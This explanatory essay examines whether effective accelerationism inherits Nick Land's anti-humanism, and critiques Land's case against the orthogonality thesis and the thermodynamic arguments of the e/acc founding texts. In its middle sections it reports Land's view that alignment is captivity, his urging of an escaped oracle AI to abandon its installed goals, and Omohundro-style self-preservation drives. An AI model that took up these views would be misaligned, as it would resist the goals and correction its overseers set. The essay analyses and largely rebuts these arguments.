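# Does effective accelerationism inherit Nick Land's anti-humanist accelerationism?

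## What Land's accelerationism says about humans, capital and intelligence

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and calls for technology, above all artificial intelligence, to grow as fast as possible. Its name comes partly from accelerationism, the older view that people should speed up the technological and economic processes of capitalism instead of resisting them. Nick Land, the philosopher most closely tied to accelerationism, expects capital and machine intelligence to outgrow humanity, and welcomes the prospect. Critics of e/acc say the movement took this attitude from Land along with the word. Its leading figures play down the link and describe an optimistic programme built on physics and markets. The dispute is hard to settle because "anti-humanism" can mean several beliefs, and a movement could take one from Land without the others.

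### From Warwick to the Dark Enlightenment

Land, born in England in 1962, taught continental philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998. There he and the cyberfeminist philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group of graduate students, artists and theorists. Cybernetics is the study of systems that regulate or amplify themselves through feedback. According to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (*The New Yorker*, 2026), the group thought it was the system underlying genetics, markets and thermodynamics. Land gave his best-known talk, "Meltdown", at a Warwick conference in 1994. The audience was tired from a rave the night before, and few of them understood it.

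The CCRU later broke with the university and moved to an apartment in Leamington Spa, according to Spike Art Magazine. Land left Warwick in 1998, had a breakdown after a period of heavy amphetamine use, and later worked in Shanghai as a journalist and editor of travel guides. By then his politics had moved far to the right. In the early 2010s he became a leading writer of neoreaction, a movement of bloggers who reject democracy and equality. One of them, Curtis Yarvin, proposed that states should run like businesses, and Land's long 2012 essay on Yarvin's writings gave the movement its other name, the Dark Enlightenment. Land objects that democracy keeps moving resources from productive people to unproductive ones, which holds back the process he wants to continue. His blog from those years, Xenosystems, went offline in 2022, and Passage Publishing published a collection of its posts in 2024.

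Land's anti-humanism predates his right-wing politics. In his earliest work he called for "feminist violence" and the overthrow of patriarchy, and *The New Yorker* finds the same scorn for what humans hold dear both before and after he moved to the right.

### Capital as a machine that assembles itself

Land's doctrine starts from the distinction in cybernetics between negative and positive feedback. Negative feedback corrects drift, as when a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature, while positive feedback amplifies it, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land describes modern history as a positive feedback loop in which commerce and industry keep strengthening each other. The loop "grows in order to grow," he writes, and nothing in it sets a level at which it should stop.

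On this account, capitalism is nothing more than the loop. Its other features are accidental, and the process drops them at some stage as it intensifies. Land uses this point against left-accelerationism, the attempt by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams in a 2013 manifesto to keep technological acceleration but get rid of capitalism. Land answers that whatever can consistently feed acceleration is capital by definition. This wins the argument too easily, since a planned economy that accelerated would also count as capitalist.

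In two essays from the 1990s, both collected in *Fanged Noumena* (2011), Land treats the loop as an intelligence. In "Machinic Desire", from 1993, that intelligence begins as the price system. Prices put technical and economic questions on one scale, so a market can settle what to build next without a planner. As finance and production automate, more of the calculation moves into machines. Land calls markets and technology working as one self-reinforcing system "technocapital", and he describes its history as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space" that has to assemble itself out of the resources of its enemy, humanity.

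People supply the resources without meaning to. Land thinks "greed" is the wrong word for what drives a financier, because he sees nothing personal in striving to double $10 billion. Someone who does it is working like a servo-mechanism, the component that keeps a machine moving towards its target, and automated finance is already replacing such people. Capital also reshapes the wants by which consumers might judge it. Land calls the old question "Do we want capitalism?" naive because nobody has a set of desires that the market hasn't shaped.

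It is unclear how literally Land means the invasion from the future. He writes of circuits that pass through future outcomes and steer desire from there, and he seems to mean this as a claim about time itself, though he offers no mechanism that a physicist would recognise. On a less literal reading, the influence comes from people's expectations of the future. Investors who believe in powerful AI fund it now, which helps to make their belief true. Land coined the word "hyperstition" for ideas that bring about their own reality. The rest of his doctrine does not depend on the literal reading.

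In "Meltdown", Land describes how a "technocapital singularity", the point at which the growth of markets and machines escapes human control or prediction, captures the Earth, starting with the Renaissance and ocean navigation. He then lists the years 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before, from 256 years down to one, so the series converges on 2012. Straight after the list, he writes his most famous line, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." This failed as a dated forecast. It works better as a picture of what he thinks acceleration is like, with each phase leaving half as much time for the next.

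### Three claims about humans

Anti-humanism is the view that human beings are not the centre or measure of history. In his writing, Land makes anti-humanist claims about agency, survival and value.

The agency claim is that capital and technology steer history, not humans. Land writes that mankind is the feedback loop's "temporary host, not its master". His best argument for this is that collective decisions take time and acceleration cuts the time available, so a public conversation about acceleration begins "just in time to be too late". He still held this view in 2026, when he told admirers in San Francisco that outside forces direct human desire towards ends nobody controls.

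The agency claim has two weaknesses. Land concedes that the loop is subject to "retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions", and a government that can slow a process has at least some influence over it. Land also says that the point of analysing capitalism is to do more of it, but if nobody controls the process, it is hard to see who could follow that advice.

The survival claim is that humans as they are now will not outlast the process, or in Land's words, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." An analogy in "Machinic Desire" underlies this claim. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. On his account, carbon molecules at first depended on the crystals, then gradually took over the copying until they no longer needed them. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that another such change was now under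 way in how information passes between generations. Land concludes that humans are the clay in this change. He does not necessarily mean that everyone dies. The people in "Meltdown" tinker with their DNA and merge with their machines, and "nothing human" would still be true if their descendants survived as something else.

The value claim is that the loss of humanity would be no reason to stop or redirect the process. "Meltdown" calls man "a problem, drag", though that might only describe capital's perspective. Land is less ambiguous in "Romantic Delusion", a post on his blog Xenosystems, where he wrote that "the organization of society to meet human needs is a degraded perversion".

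Someone can hold any of these claims without the others. Many AI risk researchers consider the end of humanity a real possibility and try to prevent it because they think it would be a catastrophe. A historian might believe that impersonal forces drive events and still expect humanity to survive indefinitely. Land holds all three claims, and his argument for the value claim, which is the hardest to defend, involves a dispute about artificial minds.

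### The case against orthogonality

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers, or humanity, intend. Much of the worry behind it rests on the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, a highly capable AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the thesis is true, the system's intelligence would not lead it to give up that goal. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a defence of the thesis from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares it to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. Bostrom's claim is about which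 combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and he does not claim that they are all equally likely or easy to build.

Land attacks the orthogonality thesis in several Xenosystems posts, chiefly "Against Orthogonality" and "Will-to-Think". He and the thesis's defenders both accept the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that an AI with almost any goal will try to preserve itself, acquire resources, use them efficiently and be creative, because doing so helps it achieve that goal. The defenders regard these "Omohundro drives" as means to whatever final goal the system has. Land replies that there is no further goal. He writes that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes," in a passage reproduced in Malcolm Pollack's critical essay *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017).

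Land concludes that advanced intelligence will come to want its own growth and will abandon whatever goal its makers gave it. He starts from the claim that goals can come only from nature, where no final value has ever arisen "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". Hypertrophy means overgrowth, so the claim is that something useful for another end grows until creatures pursue it for its own sake. Pollack finds this step plausible and gives the examples of altruism, loyalty and love, which people value for their own sake but which evolution kept because they helped to pass on genes. On Land's argument, intelligence is the instrument most likely to become an end in itself, because a better mind improves the pursuit of any goal, and a mind that can redesign itself can increase its intelligence without limit.

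Land therefore thinks a paperclip maximiser could not exist. A mind able to remake the solar system would work by revising its own methods and assumptions, and he does not believe it could do that while leaving one absurd instruction unexamined. He cites evolution as a precedent, since it selected humans for spreading their genes and humans now pursue much else. The precedent supports his claim that a mind can abandon its original goal, but not that it would then pursue intelligence. Humans took up music, gossip and religion, and very few have devoted their lives to maximising intelligence.

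"Will-to-Think" takes up a story told by defenders of orthogonality, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses because he now abhors killing, and they conclude that a rational agent protects its goals from change. Land thinks the story is too easy because Gandhi knows in advance what the pill will do, so he proposes a different pill. This one will "vastly enhance his cognitive capabilities", but it may also revise Gandhi's values in ways he cannot foresee, since only a mind that had already taken the pill could follow the revision. Gandhi has to choose between what he values now and a better ability to work out what to value. Land asks, "Is there anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing? He answers no, and he calls the desire to take the pill the will-to-think.

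Land argues, in part, that refusing the pill undermines itself. Anyone who gives reasons for refusing is relying on thought to settle the question, and so accepts its authority, while anyone who gives none has left the discussion. He also expects those who refuse to become cleverer to lose to those who accept.

But Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a way to become more intelligent that puts his values at less risk, or first spend some years thinking about what it would mean to keep them. Readers sympathetic to Land reply that those years of thought would change his values too. Perhaps they would, but a change he can follow and endorse at each step is different from taking the pill and hoping his values survive. People can also rely on thought without valuing it above everything else. A mother, for example, can reason carefully and conclude that she would rather save her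 child than become more intelligent.

The most damaging objection to the whole argument is that an instrument can be useful for every goal without becoming the final goal. Money helps with almost any project, so almost everyone wants some, but it does not follow that people want nothing else. A paperclip maximiser would build up its intelligence too, perhaps for a very long time, but only while it expected more intelligence to yield more paperclips. Eventually it would get more paperclips by turning another tonne of matter into wire than into circuitry, and it would then stop improving itself and start making paperclips, whereas a mind that wanted intelligence for its own sake would keep improving itself.

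Land's best answer is that selection will leave only minds whose goal is growth. An AI that diverts resources to paperclips has fewer left for improving itself than a rival that doesn't, and in a long enough contest the rival wins. He had made much the same argument about wealth in "Meltdown", where the pursuit of profit pushes unproductive spending aside, even among the rich.

This is a serious point, but it holds only while the contest continues. One system that beat all the others would end it, and so might an agreement among states. A paperclip maximiser could also keep pace by reinvesting everything and making no paperclips until it had won. Land and Bostrom could also both be right, because selection affects which minds last, while the orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist. Jessica Taylor, a former alignment researcher who credits Land with inspiring many of her thoughts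 on the subject, takes a position between them. She calls orthogonality a bad metaphor, because learning more tends to change what a mind wants, but she doubts that all minds end up wanting the same thing. Land's argument probably can't support much more than that.

Even if Land were right about what AIs will want, it wouldn't follow that people should welcome it, and Pollack challenges him on this point. He calls Land's refusal to look beyond nature a statement of faith. He adds that if nature is all there is, then he may choose his own goals, and he might well choose the health and happiness of human societies. Land's reply would have to be the conclusion of "Will-to-Think", where he names a superior mind Pythia, after the oracle at Delphi. Land writes that whatever anyone consistently wants "leads through Pythia", so Pythia is what we really want. This again treats a means as a goal, this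 time with human wishes in place of an AI's. People could need a superior mind to get what they want without wanting that mind for its own sake.

### Alignment as captivity

If the orthogonality thesis is true, an aligned AI has only the goals its makers gave it, so it wants to help people and alignment doesn't confine it. Land, by contrast, thinks a sufficiently advanced mind has a purpose of its own, which is to become more intelligent. If he is right, a human goal that engineers lock in works against that purpose, and alignment amounts to confinement.

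Land used this image in "Meltdown", long before his blog. There, artificial intelligence arrives as a slave "chained-up in Asimov-ROM". The phrase alludes to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require robots to protect and obey humans, and puts them in read-only memory, where the machine cannot rewrite them. The AI has to be cunning from the start because "Turing cops" are already waiting for it. These police belong to what Land calls the Human Security System, the apparatus of states, families and selves that keeps humans in charge.

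In a later post, "Pythia Unbound", Land took up Bostrom's scenario of an oracle AI that answers questions to earn presses of a reward button. The oracle wins its users' trust, escapes, and converts the Earth into machinery for pressing and guarding the button. Bostrom meant this as a warning. Land sides with the machine, but he urges it to forget the button and work on its own mind, because the button is one more goal that somebody else installed. By that standard, an AI that kept pursuing button presses or paperclips would be as unfree as one that kept serving people.

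## What e/acc's founding texts argue

Effective accelerationism takes the word "effective" from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity and want companies to develop it cautiously. The founders of e/acc opposed this view. In May 2022 four people using the Twitter names @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle published the newsletter that introduced the movement. Jezos announced on Twitter that e/acc came out of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Several users asked in reply what e/acc was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.

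Jezos and Bayeslord published a fuller answer on 10 July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points they describe as "quickly put together". Jezos kept his real name secret until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon (Fortune, 2023). Verdon is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google before he founded Extropic, an AI hardware start-up. His training is relevant because in the *Notes* he and Bayeslord try to derive a political programme from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy.

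### The argument in five steps

The argument uses two terms from physics. Free energy is energy that can do work, such as the energy in sunlight or petrol. Entropy is, roughly, disorder, and it rises as free energy runs down into waste heat. With those terms, Jezos and Bayeslord argue as follows:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. Because of it, the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at capturing energy.
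2. Life is one case of this process, since organisms that copy themselves use up free energy faster. Intelligence is another, since it helps organisms find resources.
3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made up of many agents. Under capitalism they compete, and resources go to the ones most useful to civilisation. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence too.
4. A system like this adapts best when it has plenty of variety and competition. Central control suppresses variety, and the people in control never know enough to do it well.
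5. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" by leaving the system free to adapt and hastening its limit, the technocapital singularity.

A footnote credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Jezos took the idea that companies are organisms quite literally. Mother Jones quotes a post in which he calls giving to charity a waste, because a charity is not a "self-sustaining/growing organism like a corporation", and recommends investing in start-ups instead.

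### What England's physics supports

England studies matter that loses heat to its surroundings while an outside force keeps pushing it. Just as a child's swing absorbs much more energy when the pushes match its rhythm, some arrangements of molecules absorb more energy than others from the same light or vibration. The extra energy can carry the molecules over a barrier they would rarely cross by chance. Once they release that energy as heat, it can't carry them back, so they tend to stay in the new arrangement. After many such changes, the matter may look designed to suit the force.

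Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, the paper that Jezos and Bayeslord rely on, work out what makes one outcome more likely than another. For a system that could end up in state A or state B, their result has this form:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\Delta\ln\Omega+\Delta\ln R+\Delta\Psi-\Delta\Phi$$

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements would count as the outcome, so it is higher for disordered outcomes. R is the chance of the process running in reverse, which is higher when fewer barriers lie between the start and the outcome. Ψ is the average heat the system releases on the way, divided by the temperature, and Φ is a penalty that grows the more this heat varies between routes. Other things being equal, then, a system tends towards outcomes that it reaches by reliably releasing a lot of heat.

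Step 1 keeps Ψ and drops the other three terms. Perunov and colleagues give simple examples that show why the omission matters. In one, a particle sits between two equal barriers, and an outside force shakes the left one. The particle hops left more often than right, and the leftward hops release heat, as step 1 would suggest. In another, the particle has two routes to the same place. Stronger shaking makes the heat more erratic without raising its average, and the hop becomes less likely. They conclude that dissipation is "sometimes, but not always" tied to lasting change, and they offer only a "plausibility argument" that the effect appears in large, complicated systems.

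The formula also concerns the heat a system released on its way to a state, which is different from the energy it will capture once it gets there. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, describes a simulation of a toy chemical reaction by Kachman, Owen and England that shows the difference. Absorbing a lot of energy pushed the chemicals into new states, but they absorbed less energy in those states than before. So a system can go through dissipative adaptation and become worse at capturing energy, the opposite of what step 1 predicts.

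Jezos and Bayeslord then apply the idea to the whole universe. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's derivation but objects to this use of it, because the theory covers systems that receive energy from an outside force. The Earth receives energy from the Sun, but the universe has no known outside source of energy.

Even on a planet, the theory can't predict whether life will appear. Mercury receives roughly as much total sunlight as Earth and turns it into heat without life. The comparison is slightly oversimplified, since a forest absorbs more sunlight than bare sand, but it shows that a lifeless planet can dissipate plenty of energy. And if the universe did favour whatever produces the most entropy, it would favour black holes, which hold vastly more entropy than all the stars. By the essay's calculation, throwing a supply of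 nutrients into any realistic black hole would create more entropy than letting bacteria grow on the same supply, however long they kept dividing.

England was more careful than his admirers about dissipative adaptation. In a 2015 paper, quoted in a comment under *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, he wrote that it should seem "too simple an idea to be true", partly because reality is more complicated.

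### From organisms to markets

Step 2 has some support in England's work. Perunov and colleagues note that their account and Darwin's become the same for things that copy themselves, because each act of copying must release a minimum amount of heat. But their paper does not discuss companies. When Jezos and Bayeslord turn to markets, they move from "free energy" to "utility" as if the two were interchangeable. Competition rewards what is profitable for the competitor, and economists have long known that this can differ from what is useful to everyone. For example, a fishing company can beat its rivals by emptying the sea, which leaves civilisation with fewer fish.

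Jezos and Bayeslord support the value of variety by citing Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. They write that the rate of change of average fitness is "proportional to the variance in fitness". The same arithmetic applies to markets. Suppose firms growing by 10% a year make up half of an industry and firms growing by 2% make up the other half, so average growth is 6%. After a year, the faster-growing firms make up about 52% of the industry, and average growth has risen to about 6.15%. If every firm had grown by 6%, the average would have stayed at 6%.

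But the example assumes that firms keep their growth rates from year to year. Fisher's theorem has a similar limit, since it counts only heritable variance, and biologists now usually read it as describing the effect of selection in a fixed environment. Firms in a market constantly change one another's environment. "Fitness" here also means only growth, so the theorem would apply equally well to an industry of fraudulent firms.

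A bigger problem for e/acc is that selection reduces the variety it depends on. If the fast firms in the example keep winning, they eventually take over the industry, the variance falls to zero and the improvement stops. Someone who wanted to keep the variety might well ask a regulator to break up the winners. Variety is also safe only while failures stay small. When a bad start-up goes bankrupt, the others carry on, but an AI experiment that killed everyone would leave no population for selection to improve.

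The case against central control doesn't depend on Fisher, and it is the best part of the argument. Jezos and Bayeslord write that planners work from crude models of a chaotic system, that information degrades as it passes up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top spreads to everything below. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued similarly in the 1940s that no planner could gather the knowledge that prices collect from millions of people. These are good reasons to doubt that a government could run an economy or plan the course of a technology, but they are weaker reasons to oppose a single rule. A government could ban lead in petrol without being able to predict the oil market, and it could require safety tests for AI models without knowing what people will use the models for.

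### Following the will of the universe

Even if all of this were true, and the universe did favour civilisations that capture more energy, it would not follow that anyone should help. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts alone can't establish what people ought to do, because at least one premise has to say that something is good or bad. A reader commenting under the *Notes* illustrates this with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer, saying that the universe wants her nutrients back and that her body will be very useful to the soil.

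Supporters of e/acc often reply that fighting the universe is pointless because the universe will win. The *Notes* argue similarly that a society that suppresses variety will eventually fall behind one that adapts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where is this all heading* also reads the founders as saying that people "may not have much choice in the matter".

If people had no choice, though, there would be no need for a movement to persuade them, a difficulty Land's accelerationism shares. The reply makes more sense if it means that people can delay the process but can't stop it, and that whoever slows down will lose to someone who doesn't. This is a serious argument against one country or company pausing AI development alone. It is much weaker against an agreement among all of them, and it gives nobody a reason to welcome the result. Medicine is worth having even though everyone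 eventually dies. Thermodynamics predicts that the universe will eventually run out of free energy, but that is no reason to make it happen sooner.

One e/acc thread on Twitter claimed that physics can tell us "what ought to be (what is probable)", then admitted to "purposefully misconstruing the two definitions". The argument behind the joke is that people get their values from their culture, cultures compete, and the values that survive will be those that make their holders grow in number and power. That may be true, but it is a prediction about which values will be common, not a reason to think they are good. If a brutal empire conquered the world, its values would survive and still be brutal. The prediction also doesn't clearly favour e/acc, since the Amish, who restrict the technology they use, double in number about every twenty years.

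Some supporters give a better answer by stating the missing premise, that life and intelligence are good and there should be more of them. Many people would agree, and the argument then no longer depends on physics for a value. But supporters then have to explain why this value should outweigh others, such as the welfare of people alive now. Verdon seems to accept that there are others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* that Verdon briefly conceded, in a debate with the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy, that free energy and growth were not the only things he valued for their own sake.

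### What the text says about humans

Jezos and Bayeslord write that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They contrast this with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to improve their own bodies and minds. Some members of e/acc, including Jezos, go further and call themselves post-humanists. They think consciousness and intelligence will have to move to non-biological forms to spread to the stars, and that working on the technology for this is one of the best ways to help civilisation grow.

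The *Notes* neither predict nor call for human extinction, but they don't promise biological humans a place in the future either. They describe keeping humanity as it is now, in a "static equilibrium", as a recipe for catastrophic failure. They also say that humans would never have appeared if every one of our ancestor species had been afraid of new branches splitting off from it. That is true, but the Neanderthals might have had good reason to be afraid, and our being glad that we exist doesn't show that they should have welcomed us.

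The most openly anti-humanist passage concerns ethics. Jezos and Bayeslord call it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat transhumanism as the only moral path, and they expect people to look back on such views much as we look back on geocentrism, the belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. But geocentrism was a mistake about the Earth's position, and correcting it gave no one a reason to care less about people. Someone who cares most about human beings need not be mistaken about any fact.

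Even so, Jezos and Bayeslord do not value all intelligence equally. They write of "the light of consciousness" and try to answer the fear that machines that are not conscious might replace people. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves intelligently but experiences nothing. Jezos and Bayeslord say there is "no need to worry" about zombies, because they would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage against conscious minds. The only support they give is an earlier point, where they posit that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.

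This claim is probably the weakest in the text, and much depends on it. Selection acts on what a system does. If an unconscious system did everything a conscious mind does using the same energy, selection would favor neither, and if experience used extra energy, selection would favor the unconscious system. A defender could reply that consciousness does useful work in the brain, as several scientific theories hold, but would also have to show that no unconscious machine could do the same work with as little energy. If the claim is wrong, the process that e/acc wants to speed up could fill the galaxy with machines that experience nothing, and a post-humanist who cares about consciousness should find this as terrible as anyone else does.

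The founding texts never mention by name the orthogonality thesis, which Land attacked in several essays. Land argued mainly from what an intelligent mind would want, whereas Jezos and Bayeslord say almost nothing about that and rely on selection. They expect higher forms of intelligence to be "naturally statistically favored" because these are better at finding and using resources. This is close to the selection argument that Land can still make if his main argument fails.

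Like Land's version, this argument does not refute the orthogonality thesis, since the survivors could use their resources for almost anything. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* ends with the worry that the best replicator might be "a mindless paperclipper". Jezos and Bayeslord could answer that any such replicator would at least be conscious, but only if they are right about zombies.

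## The case for inheritance and e/acc's replies

Critics who say that e/acc inherits Land's accelerationism may mean that it borrows his ideas and words, holds his doctrines, or has the same practical effect. One can be true without the others. Chemists still use Antoine Lavoisier's name for oxygen, from the Greek for "acid-former", though they no longer believe, as he did, that all acids contain it. Jezos and Bayeslord could likewise have taken Land's words without his beliefs. They could also have reached his beliefs without reading him.

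### Land's words in e/acc

Some of e/acc's borrowing from Land is open. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and Bayeslord call capitalism a form of intelligence and add in a footnote that Land "also" emphasised this, in "his original founding text for accelerationism". The word "also" suggests that Land noticed the same thing, but that they reached it by their own route, through thermodynamics. It is unclear which text they had in mind. The cultural theorist Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" only in 2010, as the philosopher Vincent Lê recounts in *The no-human future* (2026), an essay for Aeon. Land's essays of the 1990s therefore don't use the word, and his 2017 introduction to accelerationism came too late to be its founding text.

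They take the phrase "technocapital singularity" without naming him. Land had used it in "Meltdown", where the gaps between his dates keep halving. If each date marks a doubling in the power of the process, that pattern is hyperbolic growth. Writing x for the power of the process, t for time and k for a constant, it compares with ordinary exponential growth like this:

$$\text{exponential: } \frac{dx}{dt}=kx \qquad\qquad \text{hyperbolic: } \frac{dx}{dt}=kx^2$$

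Exponential growth doubles at a constant interval and always stays finite, while in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the quantity reaches infinity on a definite date. Verdon rejects the hyperbolic version. In December 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he said he expected "one big exponential", held back by physical limits such as the speed of light. That removes Land's deadline, but an exponential process can still outgrow human control.

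Verdon also uses Land's word "hyperstition". He thinks that people who obsess over AI doom make it more likely, and that optimists make a good future more likely, much as a car drifts towards whatever the driver is looking at. The idea is recognisably Land's, but Verdon thinks people can use their beliefs to get the future they want, whereas Land describes capital using people's beliefs to build itself.

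The most prominent person to borrow from Land is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has called himself an effective accelerationist. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that technology and markets together make "what Nick Land has termed the techno-capital machine". He lists Land among 56 "patron saints", along with the accounts of Jezos and Bayeslord. Being on the list doesn't mean much, since it also includes Andy Warhol, Bertrand Russell and the fictional character John Galt.

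Andreessen then rejects Land's conclusion. He writes that the machine is "not anti-human" and "may be the most pro-human thing there is", because it works for us. He adds that we "will always be the masters of technology", which is almost a word-for-word denial of Land's claim about agency.

He gives economic reasons for his confidence. Falling prices help everyone who buys things, and he thinks comparative advantage guarantees high employment whatever machines can do. Under comparative advantage, even someone who is worse than others at every task can gain from trade by doing what they are least bad at. But the principle doesn't guarantee any particular wage. If plentiful machines could do a clerk's work for a cent an hour, competition would push the clerk's wage towards a cent. The machine would then still benefit people who owned a share of it, but not obviously anyone else.

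Breland (2024), in the Mother Jones article *Merchants of Death*, traces e/acc's origins to Land's writings but notes that its proponents distance themselves from him. That was fair at the time, as Verdon had just talked to Fridman for nearly three hours without mentioning Land, although he used plenty of Land's vocabulary. But in 2026, Verdon told the physicist Steve Hsu in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an episode of the podcast Manifold, that he was "Landian" in the sense that he believes capitalism is literally an artificial intelligence algorithm.

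E/acc did borrow from Land, and its best-known founder now says so. That doesn't settle what he believes, because people can study Land closely in order to avoid his conclusions. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), for example, calls Land the sharpest thinker of accelerationism and recommends facing his arguments to find a morality that doesn't give up human agency.

### Where the doctrines agree

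Verdon and Andreessen disagree about humans nearly as much as either disagrees with Land, so it matters whom a critic has in mind.

| Question | Land | e/acc |
|---|---|---|
| Is capitalism a form of intelligence? | Yes | Yes |
| Agency: do humans steer history? | No, capital and technology do | Verdon: people can steer progress but not stop it. Andreessen: yes |
| Survival: will humans as they are now last? | No | Verdon: no, unless they change. Andreessen: expects 50 billion people or more |
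| Value: would the loss of humanity be a reason to stop? | No | Verdon: unclear, as he values intelligence in any body. Andreessen: his case rests on human welfare |
| Can intelligence go with any goal (orthogonality)? | No, advanced minds will want their own growth | No settled position |
| Is alignment desirable? | No, it is captivity | Yes, and markets should produce it |
| Is democracy desirable? | No | Andreessen: yes. Verdon: flawed, but worth protecting from an AI monopoly |

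Verdon makes two claims about agency that are hard to reconcile. He told Fridman that people have far more control over the future than they think, and urged them to go out and change it. He told Hsu much the same, but also said that nobody has the power to stop progress. Perhaps he means that people can steer progress but can't stop it. Yet he credits e/acc with helping to save AI from over-regulation, and thinks things would have gone badly if nobody had done it. If a handful of people on Twitter could push AI policy one way, their opponents could presumably have pushed it the other way, which is evidence against his claim that nobody can stop progress.

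Critics have worried most about human survival. Breland complains that e/acc neglects the role of humans in the future it imagines. Ellen Huet of Bloomberg found Verdon's post-humanism unsettling, as well as the idea that natural selection could make AI the dominant species. Zvi Mowshowitz went further in December 2023, writing that Verdon supports actions that Verdon himself expects to end humanity, and is content with that. But Mowshowitz guessed that only about 15% of people who use the e/acc label would agree.

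Verdon gave a milder account that month. When Fridman asked whether AI would replace humans, Verdon said that people would most likely augment themselves with AI and coexist with AI that has no tie to biology. Fridman then raised AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could lead to our extinction. Verdon answered that the market already selects for AIs that suit us, because people run the models they find useful and drop the rest, much as they once bred wolves into dogs.

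The comparison works only while humans choose which AIs survive. People could domesticate wolves because they controlled the food and were cleverer. If AI systems came to run companies and buy services from one another, they would also be choosing which AIs survive, and usefulness to humans would count for less. Verdon does not explain why this wouldn't happen.

By 2026 Verdon was blunter about humans who stay as they are. He told Hsu that a person can remain in an unchanged biological body and "die out", change quickly through genetic engineering, or merge with machines, which he summed up as "accelerate or die". This is the survival claim, but his reason for it is tamer than Land's. Verdon points out that humans would keep evolving even if we shut down every machine, so nothing could preserve the species exactly as it is. That is true, but it mostly doesn't address his critics' fear of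 losing everybody within a few decades, because ordinary evolution is slow enough for every generation to raise the next one.

Hsu also asked what Verdon would say to someone who felt that nothing could make up for the end of humanity. Verdon said he understood the feeling, because evolution favours creatures that want their own genes and ideas to persist. But he thought people should set that preference aside and adopt a morality that doesn't depend on what a mind is made of. Later he described more intelligence for civilisation as "the ultimate good".

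This is the closest Verdon comes to Land's value claim, but the argument for it is weak. Evolution also explains why people are curious and admire intelligence, so if an evolutionary origin discredits attachment to humanity, it discredits attachment to intelligence too. He also doesn't hold the impartial view consistently. He told Hsu that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics, but he also warned against causing "unnecessary suffering" and defended decentralised AI by saying it would save lives.

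His defenders reply that he values consciousness, so an AI that murdered everyone and left less consciousness in the world would be a disaster by his own standards. This is a good answer to the charge that he doesn't mind a massacre. But by the same standard, a future in which conscious machines outnumber the humans they replace might be an improvement.

### Alignment, orthogonality and democracy

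The disagreement with Land is much clearer on alignment. Land thinks that giving an advanced mind human goals imprisons it. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he wants AI to do what its users want, and that markets are the best way to achieve this. He thinks whoever deploys a system should be liable for what it does. Companies would then refuse to buy unreliable AI, and independent auditors would appear to certify good products.

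Liability may work well for ordinary failures, such as a program that gives bad tax advice, but it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. A firm worth $10 billion loses no more from an accident that does $1 trillion of damage than from one that does $10 billion. A big enough catastrophe might also leave no working courts in which to sue.

Verdon is now interested in aligning humans with machines as well as machines with humans. He told Hsu that he wants to know how to align "humans and our culture" with the persistence of machines. His reasoning is partly defensive. He thinks that today's AI systems have little or no drive to preserve themselves, but that this could change, and that people who threaten to bomb data centres would then be provoking a conflict with them. Land would welcome the concern for machines but would be less pleased with the premise that an AI's drives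 depend on how people build it, which is nearer to Bostrom's view than to his. Verdon doesn't hold to that premise consistently, since he also says that every system tries to maximise its own persistence.

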